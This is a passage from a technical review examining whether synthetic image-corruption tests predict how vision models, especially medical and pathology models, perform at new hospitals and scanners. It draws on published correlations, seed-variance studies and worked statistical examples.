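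It probably carries over to some extent, because hospitals B and C can differ from the training hospital in patients and labels as well as in image quality. But D may differ in other ways. If B and C use the same make of scanner as the training hospital and D does not, their images will provide little information about D's scanner.

### Two answers from the same photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 2020 and found that robustness to corruption did not imply robustness to real changes in the data. On ImageNet-V2, which repeated the original photo collection, clean accuracy explained almost all the differences between ordinary models (r² rounds to 1.00), so a corruption score could add very little.

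They then asked whether models with high effective robustness on corrupted images also had it on real images. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy exceeds what its clean results would predict. The table gives Pearson's r with the ordinary models excluded. Most of the remaining models had special robustness training or extra training data. The last two columns show the corruptions with the highest and lowest correlations.

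| Real images | All corruptions averaged | Highest single corruption | Lowest single corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.25 | 0.56 (brightness) | −0.06 (impulse noise) |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions | 0.06 | 0.48 (brightness) | −0.14 (shot noise) |
| Video frames, first collection | 0.60 | 0.67 (Gaussian blur) | −0.04 (fog) |
| Video frames, second collection | 0.50 | 0.57 (Gaussian blur) | −0.07 (fog) |
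| Worst of several neighbouring frames, first collection | 0.65 | 0.80 (JPEG compression, spatter) | −0.64 (fog) |
| Worst of several neighbouring frames, second collection | 0.52 | 0.66 (spatter, speckle noise) | −0.60 (fog) |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 0.02 | 0.16 (brightness) | −0.15 (elastic distortion) |

Corruption scores added information beyond ordinary test accuracy for video frames, but little or none for the new collections of photographs. No single corruption worked everywhere, so a team could not have known in advance which one to use.

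The correlation also depended on how the corruption was applied. For ObjectNet, the correlation for brightness was 0.48 with the published ImageNet-C files but 0.11 when Taori and colleagues brightened the images in memory. JPEG compression of the stored files may be part of the reason. Training on corruptions with high correlations, such as brightness or blur, did not give models substantial effective robustness on the new photo collections.

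Laugros and colleagues appear to contradict all this. Across 21 models, they found that accuracy lost on ImageNet-C correlated at 0.86 with accuracy lost on ImageNet-V2, compared with Taori and colleagues' 0.25. The two studies used different models, but most of the gap probably comes from how they treated clean accuracy. Laugros and colleagues did not remove its effect, because they judged their models' clean accuracies to be comparable. Yet their models included a plain ResNet-18, a plain ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist tampering, and models of these three kinds score 69.8%, 76.1% and 62.4% on clean images in Taori and colleagues' list. Differences in clean accuracy that large could be enough to make the two losses rise and fall together.

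The ImageNet-V2 result applies to hospitals only where clean accuracy predicts external accuracy as well as it does on ImageNet-V2. But in the cervical-cell study by Zhang and colleagues, clean error was almost unrelated to error at the new hospitals.

### Snow, fog and night on the road

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, by Agnihotri and colleagues, is the strongest recent evidence on the other side. They tested models trained to label each pixel of street photographs taken in ordinary weather. The test images were the same kind of photographs with 15 synthetic corruptions, all at severity 3, and real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. They measured *mean intersection over union*, which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over the types of object.

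| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues do not report adjusting for clean accuracy, and their models ranged from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). Their study therefore cannot show that corruption scores add anything to clean accuracy.

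The same group's larger benchmark, *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, covers 76 trained models for labelling pixels and finds only "some correlation" between clean performance and performance under the worst corruption. DeepLabV3, for example, performed poorly under corruption. This suggests that corruption scores in this field contain information that clean scores lack, but the benchmark does not test whether that information also predicts results in real bad weather.

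The spread from 0.270 to 0.867 is too wide for chance alone to explain. The study lists 26 combinations of design and backbone for these street scenes. Counting each as an independent model gives a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.94 for snow, but −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and −0.13 to 0.60 for brightness. The true intervals are somewhat wider because many of the models share parts.

Neither a corruption's name nor its appearance was a good guide to how well it predicted performance in real conditions. Synthetic frost, which lays a picture of frost over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but synthetic fog ignores distance. The brightness corruption makes an image lighter, while night makes it darker and adds headlights and glare. Synthetic snow had the highest correlation, although Agnihotri and colleagues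 note that it looks different from real snow to people.

The snow result may also have nothing to do with snow, since synthetic snow could simply be a hard test that separates strong models from weak ones. To find out, a study would have to check whether synthetic snow predicts results on real snow better than it predicts results at night or in fog, after adjusting for clean accuracy. A medical team could run the same check on a corruption called "stain shift" or "scanner noise" if it has external images from more than one kind of change.

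### Newer pretrained models

Most of the models in these studies were trained on ImageNet or a similar collection. Newer models are often trained on enormous numbers of web images, which may weaken the link between corruption scores and real results. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to such models, because web images already include plenty of blur and JPEG compression. Recent models score so close to the top of these older benchmarks that a high score may only reflect their training data. The paper therefore introduces six new kinds of distortion that web images are unlikely to contain.

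The same could happen with medical models pretrained on large archives of slides or X-rays, which will also contain blurred and compressed images.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 models on everyday images. The researchers divided each model's accuracy on ImageNet-C by its clean accuracy, and did the same for its accuracy on sketches, artworks, silhouettes and similar images. A ratio of 1 means no loss of accuracy. The table shows how the average ratios differ between comparable groups of models.

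| Change in the models | Corrupted images | Sketches, artworks and similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers trained on a larger image collection | 0.69 to 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Pretraining without labels, then retraining the whole network | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.58 to 0.73 |
| Convolutional networks trained on a larger image collection | 0.67 to 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.60 |
| Training on a mix of labelled and unlabelled images | 0.58 to 0.45 | 0.59 to 0.59 |
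| Training to resist tampering | 0.66 to 0.62 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Models that link images with text | 0.62 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 1.00 |

Hesse and colleagues made ten such comparisons in all. The two kinds of robustness changed in the same direction in five and in opposite directions in three. In the other two, only the result on corrupted images changed. Some changes, such as the drop from 0.62 to 0.60, are small enough to be chance. But the rise from 0.56 to 1.00 is too large to be chance, and the corruption test did not predict it.

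This result is limited evidence about hospitals because dividing by clean accuracy does not remove its effect as completely as fitting a line does. The external images may also have been easier in some respects, since CLIP-L/14, a model that links images with text, scored 1.04, where 1 would mean no loss. Its web training data may also have included many sketches and artworks. A pathology model could gain a similar advantage if its pretraining slides came from the same scanners as the new hospital's.

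*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) comes closer to medicine because its real-world datasets include Camelyon17, the tissue collection that Wenzel and colleagues also used. Large pretrained models did well on datasets with deliberately constructed changes but were often of limited help on real-world datasets. This is a reason to distrust good results on artificial changes in general, but it does not test corruption scores. None of these three newer studies repeats Wenzel and colleagues' adjustment on hospital images.

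### What is known for hospital images

Camelyon17 is the only one of the 172 pairs in which the networks moved to a new hospital. The task was to find tumour tissue in small patches of lymph-node slides. Wenzel and colleagues give the average error rates for each design:

| Design | Clean error | Error at the other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.022 | 0.156 |
| ViT-B | 0.024 | 0.148 |
| Mixer | 0.025 | 0.154 |
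| Swin | 0.026 | 0.137 |
| ResMLP | 0.032 | 0.157 |
| ResNet50 | 0.036 | 0.195 |
| DenseNet169 | 0.036 | 0.169 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.039 | 0.194 |
| gMLP | 0.041 | 0.214 |

Every design made roughly five to seven times as many errors at the other hospital, so clean error did not predict the size of the loss. The designs' ranking by clean error was still fairly close to their ranking there, with a rank correlation of 0.82. DeiT had the lowest clean error but came fourth at the other hospital, and choosing it over Swin would have lowered accuracy there by about two percentage points. The standard errors at the other hospital run from 0.015 to 0.045, so the order of the best five designs could easily be due to chance.

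The averages also make clean error look more useful than it is for a single network. A hospital installs one trained network, and networks with nearly the same clean accuracy on Camelyon17 varied widely in accuracy at the other hospital. A corruption test might be useful here, where the clean test cannot separate the candidates. The overall figure of 0.01 does not rule that out, because Camelyon17 has only a tenth of the weight in that average, so even a correlation of 0.5 on this task would have raised it by only 0.05.

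Zhang and colleagues' cervical-cell results allow a rough version of the missing calculation. Adjusting for clean error raises the corruption score's correlation from 0.45 to a partial correlation of about 0.51. In Wenzel and colleagues' average, by contrast, the adjustment weakened the score as a predictor.

The 95% interval around 0.51 would run from 0.18 to 0.74 with 30 independent models, but from −0.23 to 0.88 with ten, which is closer to the number of different designs. A repeat with 30 or more different designs, tested at several hospitals, would show whether the corruption test helps when clean results are nearly tied.

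## Choosing between models with equal test accuracy

A corruption score would be most useful when the candidate models have nearly equal accuracy on the clean test. For example, if a developer runs the same training program five times and changes only the random seed, which determines things like the network's starting weights, the five models will usually have almost the same clean accuracy but may perform differently at a new hospital.

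### How one recipe produces different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). One training recipe can produce many models that score the same on the clean test but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose lung texture and image contrast predict pneumonia equally well at the training hospital. A model scores the same on the clean test whichever it uses, so which one it learns is a matter of chance. If a new hospital's scanner handles contrast differently, only the models that learned texture will keep working.

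The shortcut in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study was a different problem from underspecification. Any network could score better on their pooled data by recognising the hospital, so retraining with another seed would probably have produced the same fault. With underspecification, some of the tied models may be good, but they are hard to identify.

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model several times with different seeds, confirm that the resulting models score equally well on clean test data, and then compare them on a harder test. Very small differences in training can produce different models. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 in a network for everyday images. After long training, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared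 with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

### Ten retinal models and a new camera

D'Amour and colleagues applied this method to a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it ten times on retinal photographs from the United States and India, changing only the random starting weights of the fine-tuning stage. They tested all ten models on a standard set of 3,712 images and on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data.

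AUC varied more between the models on the new camera (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007 in a test comparing the two standard deviations). The small number of new-camera images may still account for part of the difference. The test allowed for uncertainty in each standard deviation, but a small test set also tends to inflate the standard deviation, because different models do well on different images by chance. Jordan proves this for error rates.

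Two of the ten models also differed in calibration. Their calibration was nearly identical on each of the four familiar types of camera but clearly different on the new one. A clinic that acts on predicted risks might therefore refer different patients depending on which of the two it installed, and the standard test would not have revealed this. D'Amour and colleagues show only this pair, so it is unclear how typical the difference is.

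Their results for skin photographs are weaker. Ten models that differed only in random seed varied in accuracy within each of four skin types, but for only one type was the variation larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03). With four tests, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

### Corruptions separate tied models, but inconsistently

D'Amour and colleagues ran corruption tests on models for everyday images, but not on the medical models. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks with different seeds and fine-tuned BiT, a larger pretrained network, 30 times. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. The corruptions are from ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

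| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (real photographs) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the results are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would typically differ in accuracy by about 11 percentage points on pixelated images but only half a point on clean ones. A corruption test can therefore distinguish between models that score almost the same on clean images.

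Different corruptions favoured different models. Models' scores on one corruption correlated so weakly with their scores on another that every 95% interval included zero, which with 50 models means no correlation was stronger than about 0.28. A network that handled pixelation well was not noticeably better at handling motion blur. If robustness doesn't carry over between artificial changes to the same photographs, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a new scanner.

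Averaging the corruptions does not solve this. If the four corruptions in the table were uncorrelated, pixelation would account for about four-fifths of the variation in the ResNets' average score, because it has the largest standard deviation. For BiT, contrast would account for nearly three-quarters. The average would therefore mostly measure resistance to one corruption, and which one would depend on the network. A team can avoid this by dividing each corruption's results by their standard deviation across the candidates before averaging, but the score could still be irrelevant to the new hospital.

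Jordan found a similar pattern with real images, using 1,000 ResNet-18 networks that differed only in seed. After removing noise from the limited number of test images, Jordan estimated that accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.26 on sketches. Among the ten possible pairs of five test sets, nine had an r² below 0.01. The other pair, the sketches and a collection of artworks and other renditions, had an r² of 0.14, probably because both contain many sketch-like images. A tie-breaking test may therefore need to closely resemble the change at the new hospital, and even then it may predict only a small part of the differences between models.

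### Tied models at an unseen hospital

The widest differences between medical models with equal test accuracy come from Camelyon17-WILDS, a version of the Dutch lymph-node collection. Models train on slides from three hospitals and are tested on 10 slides from another. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced this benchmark, reports results for ten DenseNet-121 networks that differ only in random seed. They averaged 98.7% accuracy on clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but 65.8% at the unseen hospital, with a standard deviation of 4.9. At that spread, the best and worst of ten networks would typically be about 15 points apart.

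*WILDS* concludes that some models do well in both places, but that nobody can reliably identify them from the training and validation data. It therefore asks researchers to report results from ten seeds on this dataset instead of the usual three.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a wider range of designs on the same data. Models with about 95% clean accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the unseen hospital. This range reflects differences in design as well as seed, because averaging each design over ten seeds barely changed how well clean accuracy predicted external accuracy (r² went from 0.40 to 0.39).

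Miller and colleagues then trained the models on images with random colour changes that imitate the differences between hospitals. This raised accuracy at the unseen hospital and narrowed the spread, but large differences remained. Clean accuracy now predicted external accuracy much better, with an r² of 0.77 for single networks and 0.95 after averaging over ten seeds. It was now a good guide to which design did best on average, but much less useful for choosing which seed of that design to install. A team that expects a change of stain may gain more by training on colour changes than by using them only in a corruption test.

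Camelyon17-WILDS probably exaggerates the problem. The clean images are patches from the same slides as the training images, so models can easily score well on them. The benchmark's creators also chose the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive. And ten slides are a small sample, however many patches they yield. In a simulation with everyday images, Miller and colleagues found that test sets made of many altered copies of a few originals greatly increased the apparent differences between models.

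Choosing a model because its clean score is slightly higher can lower accuracy at a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of each of the ten *WILDS* networks, varying the seed and the length of training. Changing the seed made little difference, so most of the variation between the original networks must come from their earlier layers. When the length of training varied, slightly higher clean accuracy tended to go with lower accuracy at the unseen hospital in nearly all ten networks.

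### Whether newer pretrained models still vary

The *WILDS* networks were trained from scratch, whereas many medical teams now start from a pretrained model. When Miller and colleagues tested models pretrained on ImageNet, external accuracy still varied widely, and clean accuracy explained almost none of the variation (r² = 0.05).

Studies from 2026 show that the random seed still matters for some models pretrained on medical images and hardly at all for others. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models on chest X-rays with three seeds each. The standard deviation of AUC was 0.001 or less for two of them, 0.006 for the third and 0.014 for the fourth, enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. *GLINT* (2026), which trained a model linking chest X-rays with text, reports AUC standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.009 across several public collections. *MVC-Bench*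 (2026) found that calibration also varied much more between seeds for some models than for others.

The variation is smaller in *Nanopath* (2026), which trained pathology foundation models with two recipes and three seeds per recipe. The standard deviation of the overall benchmark score was 0.0023 for one recipe and 0.0004 for the other. However, an overall score can hide larger differences at a single hospital.

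In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), repeating a training run for outlining polyps with the same seed changed the Dice score by up to 0.013 on outside images but by only 0.004 on validation images. The seed did not control every random step.

*Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about liver CT scans, using four methods with three seeds each. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points on internal images and from 0.5 to 1.1 on external ones, so it was not clearly larger on external images. But three seeds give only a rough estimate. If accuracy is normally distributed across seeds, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the reported one.

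None of these models varied nearly as much as the *WILDS* networks. The results do not show whether pretrained medical models generally vary more at new hospitals than on the clean test.

### The experiment that would test a tie-breaker

None of the studies reviewed has used real images from new hospitals to test whether corruption scores can identify the best of several medical models that differ only in seed. D'Amour et al. tested everyday-image models on corrupted images and retinal models on images from a new camera, but did not run both tests on the same medical models. Islam et al. present stress testing as a way to distinguish models with equal test accuracy, but compared models of different designs. Zhang et al. and Stammel et al. trained each design with only three seeds, too few to show whether the score ranks seeds correctly.

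A direct test would train one recipe with about 50 random seeds. If the true correlation between corruption score and external accuracy were 0.4, 50 models would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting it. At that correlation, the model with the higher corruption score would be the better of two about 63% of the time. The seeds should affect the layers that learn to recognise image features, since Teney and colleagues found that reseeding the last layer changed little. The researchers should fix the corruptions and the scoring formula before seeing any external results, and leave out corruptions that resemble the training augmentations.

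The researchers then need to test the models at several new hospitals, perhaps five, some with the same make of scanner as the training hospitals and some with a different make. They should calculate the rank correlation separately for each hospital.

Jordan's work can help determine how many test images are needed. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the noise in a model's measured error rate has a standard deviation of roughly √[error rate ÷ (2 × number of images)]. This formula assumes a form of calibration that may fail at a new hospital, so it is only a guide. With a 10% error rate and 2,000 images, each from a different patient, the standard deviation is about 0.5 percentage points. If the models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of one point, this noise would limit the highest observable correlation to about 0.89. With only 287 images, the limit would be about 0.60.

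Jordan also gives a formula for checking whether the models really differ at a hospital:

real variance = [n ÷ (n − 1)] × {observed variance of the error rate − [sum of p × (1 − p) over all images] ÷ n²}

Here n is the number of images and p is the share of models that get a given image wrong. The images must be independent, so the formula would be misleading for thousands of patches from ten slides. If the real variance is close to zero, the team can install any of the models.

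A tie-breaker is also worth more when the models differ more. Suppose a team picks the model with the best corruption score out of five, and the true correlation is 0.4. If the standard deviation between models were 4.9 percentage points, as in *WILDS*, the team would gain about 2.3 points of accuracy on average over choosing at random. If the standard deviation were 0.5 points, the gain would be about 0.2 points.

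The experiment should also compare the corruption score with accuracy on a small set of labelled local images. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.9987 between models' accuracy on fewer than 1,000 labelled patches from the unseen Camelyon17-WILDS hospital and their accuracy on that hospital's test set. Predicting test accuracy is easier here than it would be with new patients because both sets of patches come from the same few slides, but this correlation would still be hard for a corruption score to match.

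Researchers could run a small pilot on the ten *WILDS* networks that Teney and colleagues reused. They would test the networks on corrupted versions of the clean images and compare the scores with the existing results from the unseen hospital. With only ten networks, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 for its 95% confidence interval to exclude zero.

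## Why corruption tests miss real scanner and hospital changes

When two models tie on the clean test, the one that scores higher on a corruption test can still do worse at a new hospital. This can happen whenever the corruption damages one kind of information in the images and the new hospital changes another.

### Two tied models that swap places

Suppose half the patients are ill and each image contains two clues to the diagnosis: fine tissue detail, and a colour that happens to accompany the disease at the training hospital. Each clue is a number drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of +1 for ill patients or −1 for healthy ones. Model A uses only tissue detail, model B uses only colour, and each classifies a patient as ill when its number is above zero. Both are right for 84.1% of patients, because zero is one standard deviation from each group's mean.

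The corruption test adds noise with a variance of 3 to the fine detail, which raises its variance to 4 and its standard deviation to 2. Zero is then only half a standard deviation from each average, so model A's accuracy falls to 69.1%. Model B's accuracy doesn't change because it ignores fine detail.

The new hospital uses a different stain, which lowers the colour clue by 1 in every image. The clue now averages 0 in ill patients and −2 in healthy ones. Model B detects 50% of the ill patients and correctly classifies 97.7% of the healthy ones, for an accuracy of 73.9%. Model A performs as well as before.

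| Model | Clean test | Noise on fine detail | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (tissue detail) | 84.1% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| B (colour) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 73.9% |

Adding a colour corruption to the test would not necessarily fix the ranking. Even if the developer guessed the exact colour shift and averaged the colour and noise scores, model B would still score higher than model A, at 79.0% to 76.6%. The noise happened to be the stronger corruption, so it had more effect on the average.

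AUC would not show the failure. The new stain lowers all of model B's scores by the same amount, so the patients' ranking stays the same and the AUC is 0.921 at both hospitals. But a clinic that kept the original cut-off would miss half of its ill patients instead of 16%.

### When clean accuracy is enough, and when it is not

Miller and colleagues use a larger version of this set-up to explain why clean accuracy sometimes predicts accuracy elsewhere almost perfectly. They model each image as a list of d numbers. These lists average μ for one class and −μ for the other, and within each class every number has a standard deviation of σ. At the new site, μ becomes αμ + βΔ and σ becomes γσ. An α below 1 means weaker clues, a γ above 1 means noisier images, and βΔ is a shift of size β in a random direction Δ.

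A linear model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. For any such model, the theory gives:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α ÷ γ) × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + remainder

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into standard deviations, so 84.1% becomes 1. The factor α ÷ γ is the same for every model, so all the models fall on one straight line. The remainder depends on how far the model's weights point in the direction Δ. When the number of features, d, is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given set of weights, so the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √d.

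For example, if α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 90% clean accuracy gets about 81.5% at the new site, and one with 80% gets about 72.2%. Both lose a lot of accuracy, but the clean test ranks them correctly, so a corruption test could not improve the ranking.

The remainder is small only if the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. A model that uses stain colour as a clue has weights that point in the direction a new stain moves the images. Miller and colleagues note that the line can also break down if an adversary picks the shift after seeing the models. A change of stain can have a similar effect on a model that depends on colour, even though the hospital doesn't intend it.

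The line can also break when the *covariance* changes, meaning how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose one model uses a clue that averages ±0.5 with a variance of 0.25, and another uses a clue that averages ±2 with a variance of 4. Both are 84.1% accurate. Adding noise with a variance of 1 to every feature cuts the first model's accuracy to 67.3% and the second's only to 81.4%, because the noise is large compared with the first clue's variation and small compared with the second's. If all the variances instead changed by the same factor at the new site, the two models would stay tied.

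Miller and colleagues checked this prediction on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny everyday photographs. When they added independent noise of equal strength to every pixel, accuracy on the clean images explained less than half of the variation in accuracy on the noisy ones (R² = 0.44). When they used noise with the same covariance as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the matched noise forms soft blotches. Independent noise also adds speckle to the fine detail, where photographs vary little.

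If models' accuracy on corrupted images follows a linear trend with their clean accuracy, the corruption test adds little to the clean result. A corruption that breaks this trend adds information about the models, but that information helps a hospital only if its own images break the trend in a similar way. The theory explains how model rankings can change but not how often they do, because it covers linear models and Miller and colleagues did not test covariance-matched noise on hospital images.

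### Several properties change together

A new slide scanner changes several properties of an image at once. Carloni and colleagues explain that the scanner's optics affect sharpness, its light source affects contrast and can introduce artefacts, and the manufacturer's software affects compression and other processing. Most corruption tests apply these changes one at a time and average the results.

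The accuracy lost to each change separately does not determine the loss when both occur together. Suppose an invented model relies on a single clue that averages +2 for one class and −2 for the other, with a variance of 1, giving an accuracy of 97.7%. If either dimmer light or the manufacturer's colour processing lowers the clue by 1, accuracy falls to 92.0%, a loss of 5.7 percentage points. A scanner with both changes lowers the clue by 2, and accuracy falls to 75.0%, a loss of 22.7 points. If the colour processing had instead raised the clue by 1, the two changes would have cancelled out.

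A model may cope with each corruption separately but still fail on a new scanner. This could be one reason the generic corruptions that Stammel and colleagues used understated the drop in performance when pneumonia models moved from IDC to Philips X-rays. By contrast, every corrupted image had several defects at once in the colonoscopy study by Wu and colleagues, where the two tests agreed most closely.

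In the rescanning study by Carloni and colleagues, the five foundation models had a coefficient of variation of 0.12 to 0.17 between two magnifications on the same device, compared with 0.32 to 0.45 across the six devices. Two scans tend to vary less than six, but for normally distributed scores that would explain a factor of about 1.5 at most, and the observed factor was 2.5 to 3.5. A corruption that only lowered the resolution would therefore probably miss most of the effect of changing scanners.

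Making a corruption stronger does not solve this, because the total amount of change in an image is a poor guide to how much performance will drop. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, trained networks to find dividing cells in breast tumour images from several scanners. The average F1 score was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the networks were trained on images from one scanner and tested on images from another. A general measure of the distance between the sets of images did not reflect these losses.

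### The same shift in every image

A stain or scanner is more likely to shift all patients' scores in the same direction than random noise, which raises some and lowers others, because a stain or scanner affects every image similarly. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows lymph-node tissue of the same biological class from different Dutch hospitals, and the images from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Radboud. A brightness corruption also affects every image similarly, but the developer chooses its direction and strength without measuring the new hospital's images.

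As with model B, a consistent shift can move patients across the cut-off while barely changing AUC. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* by scanning 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners. They trained small classifiers on the outputs of 14 pretrained networks, 13 of them built for pathology, to predict tumour grade and three receptors that guide treatment. The training slides came from a separate public collection.

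AUC was largely similar across the five scanners, although one gave consistently lower results for tumour grade with most networks. But for most pairs of scanners, the same slides received systematically different probabilities, so a fixed cut-off would flag different patients depending on the scanner. Thiringer and colleagues measured agreement between the final classifications with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the network and the task.

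Two of the five devices were the same model of scanner, and the networks treated their images as nearly identical, so the differences came mostly from the scanners' design rather than random variation between machines. A corruption test would need to imitate that design to predict the shift in probabilities. Even a study that used real scans could miss the shift if it reported only AUC.

Some models do give stable scores across scanners. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* describes a tool that tests for a genetic feature of bowel cancer. When the same slides were scanned on two devices, the tool had an AUC of 0.88 on both, and its scores had a correlation of 0.98. Two other approaches had correlations of only 0.82 and 0.70.

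A model that is stable across one set of scanners may not be stable across another. CONCHv1.5, a network trained on images and text, was among the most consistent in the Stockholm study. But in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue and bone tumours, its accuracy dropped noticeably when the training slides came from a Hamamatsu or 3DHistech scanner and the test slides from an Aperio. UNI2 was stable in the tumour study, but in the Stockholm study its internal representation of a slide changed more between scanners than almost any other network's. If models rank differently under different scanner changes, a single generic corruption score cannot predict all of those rankings.

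The effect of a scanner change also depends on the type of imaging. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that changing scanners lowered performance in 11 of 14 settings, with losses that were largest in MRI, moderate in X-ray and minimal in CT. One likely reason is that CT brightness follows a standard scale of tissue density, while brightness in ordinary MRI has no fixed unit. A test that applies the same corruption severities to CT and MRI would not reflect that difference.

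### Hospital patterns as clues to the diagnosis

A scanner's pattern does more harm if a model has learned to use it as evidence of disease. This can happen when hospital and diagnosis are linked in the training data. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that each site code in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour slides, stands for one hospital and one type of cancer. A model that recognised the site from the slide's appearance could therefore predict the type of cancer without using any features of the tumour.

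Pathology foundation models carry enough information to do this. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 small TCGA images covering five cancer types and five centres. A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, so researchers can find the images it represents most similarly. De Jong and colleagues took the 50 nearest neighbours of each image and calculated a *robustness index*:

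robustness index = number of neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ number of neighbours from the same centre

An index above 1 means that similarity depends more on the cancer than on the centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's output with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%.

Recording the centre is harmless if the final classifier ignores it, so de Jong and colleagues also looked at mistakes. They classified each image by its nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours that had led to a wrong answer. In Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest such neighbours came from the same centre as the misclassified image, compared with the 20% expected if centres had no influence.

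Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended this work into a benchmark called PathoROB, with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. All 20 of the models they tested fell short of full robustness. PathoROB uses a revised index that counts only two kinds of neighbour:

revised index = S ÷ (S + O)

S is the number of neighbours with the same class from a different centre, and O is the number with a different class from the same centre. An index of 1 means biology alone determines these cases, and 0 means the centre alone does. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the models' outputs for each centre did not eliminate the performance drops between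 centres. A colour corruption is therefore unlikely to capture the whole problem.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in how Phikon-v2 represents the Dutch lymph-node slides. Slides from the three hospitals that share a scanner model form one cluster, and slides from the other two hospitals, each with its own scanner, form separate clusters. Automatic grouping of the images matched the hospitals moderately well and the presence of tumour not at all. The three hospitals with the same scanner model each prepared their own slides, so the scanner probably mattered more than the stain for this model.

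A model's resistance to corruption is a poor predictor of how strongly it encodes which hospital an image came from. The table lists Filiot and colleagues' PathoROB scores beside the corruption results of Yajnik and colleagues, who tested many of the same models.

| Model | Under corruption | Revised index, Dutch lymph nodes | Revised index, average of three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | Ahead | 0.799 | 0.858 |
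| H-Optimus-0 | Middling | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| UNI2 | Ahead | 0.544 | 0.757 |
| Phikon-v2 | Ahead | 0.019 | 0.469 |
| Phikon (first version) | Behind | 0.011 | 0.476 |

Phikon-v2 did better under corruption than the first version of Phikon, yet both models group the lymph-node images almost entirely by hospital. A team that relied on the corruption test could have chosen Phikon-v2 as one of the safer models. The comparison is indirect, because the robustness index measures how a model represents images rather than how accurate it is at a new hospital. The corruption results also come from Yajnik and colleagues' worst-case settings.

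Even two tests based on real differences can disagree. Virchow2 has one of the best PathoROB robustness indices, but in the Stockholm study it was among the worst at keeping the same slides close together across all five scanners. PathoROB compares centres, which differ in staining and tissue preparation as well as scanners, whereas Thiringer and colleagues changed only the scanner.

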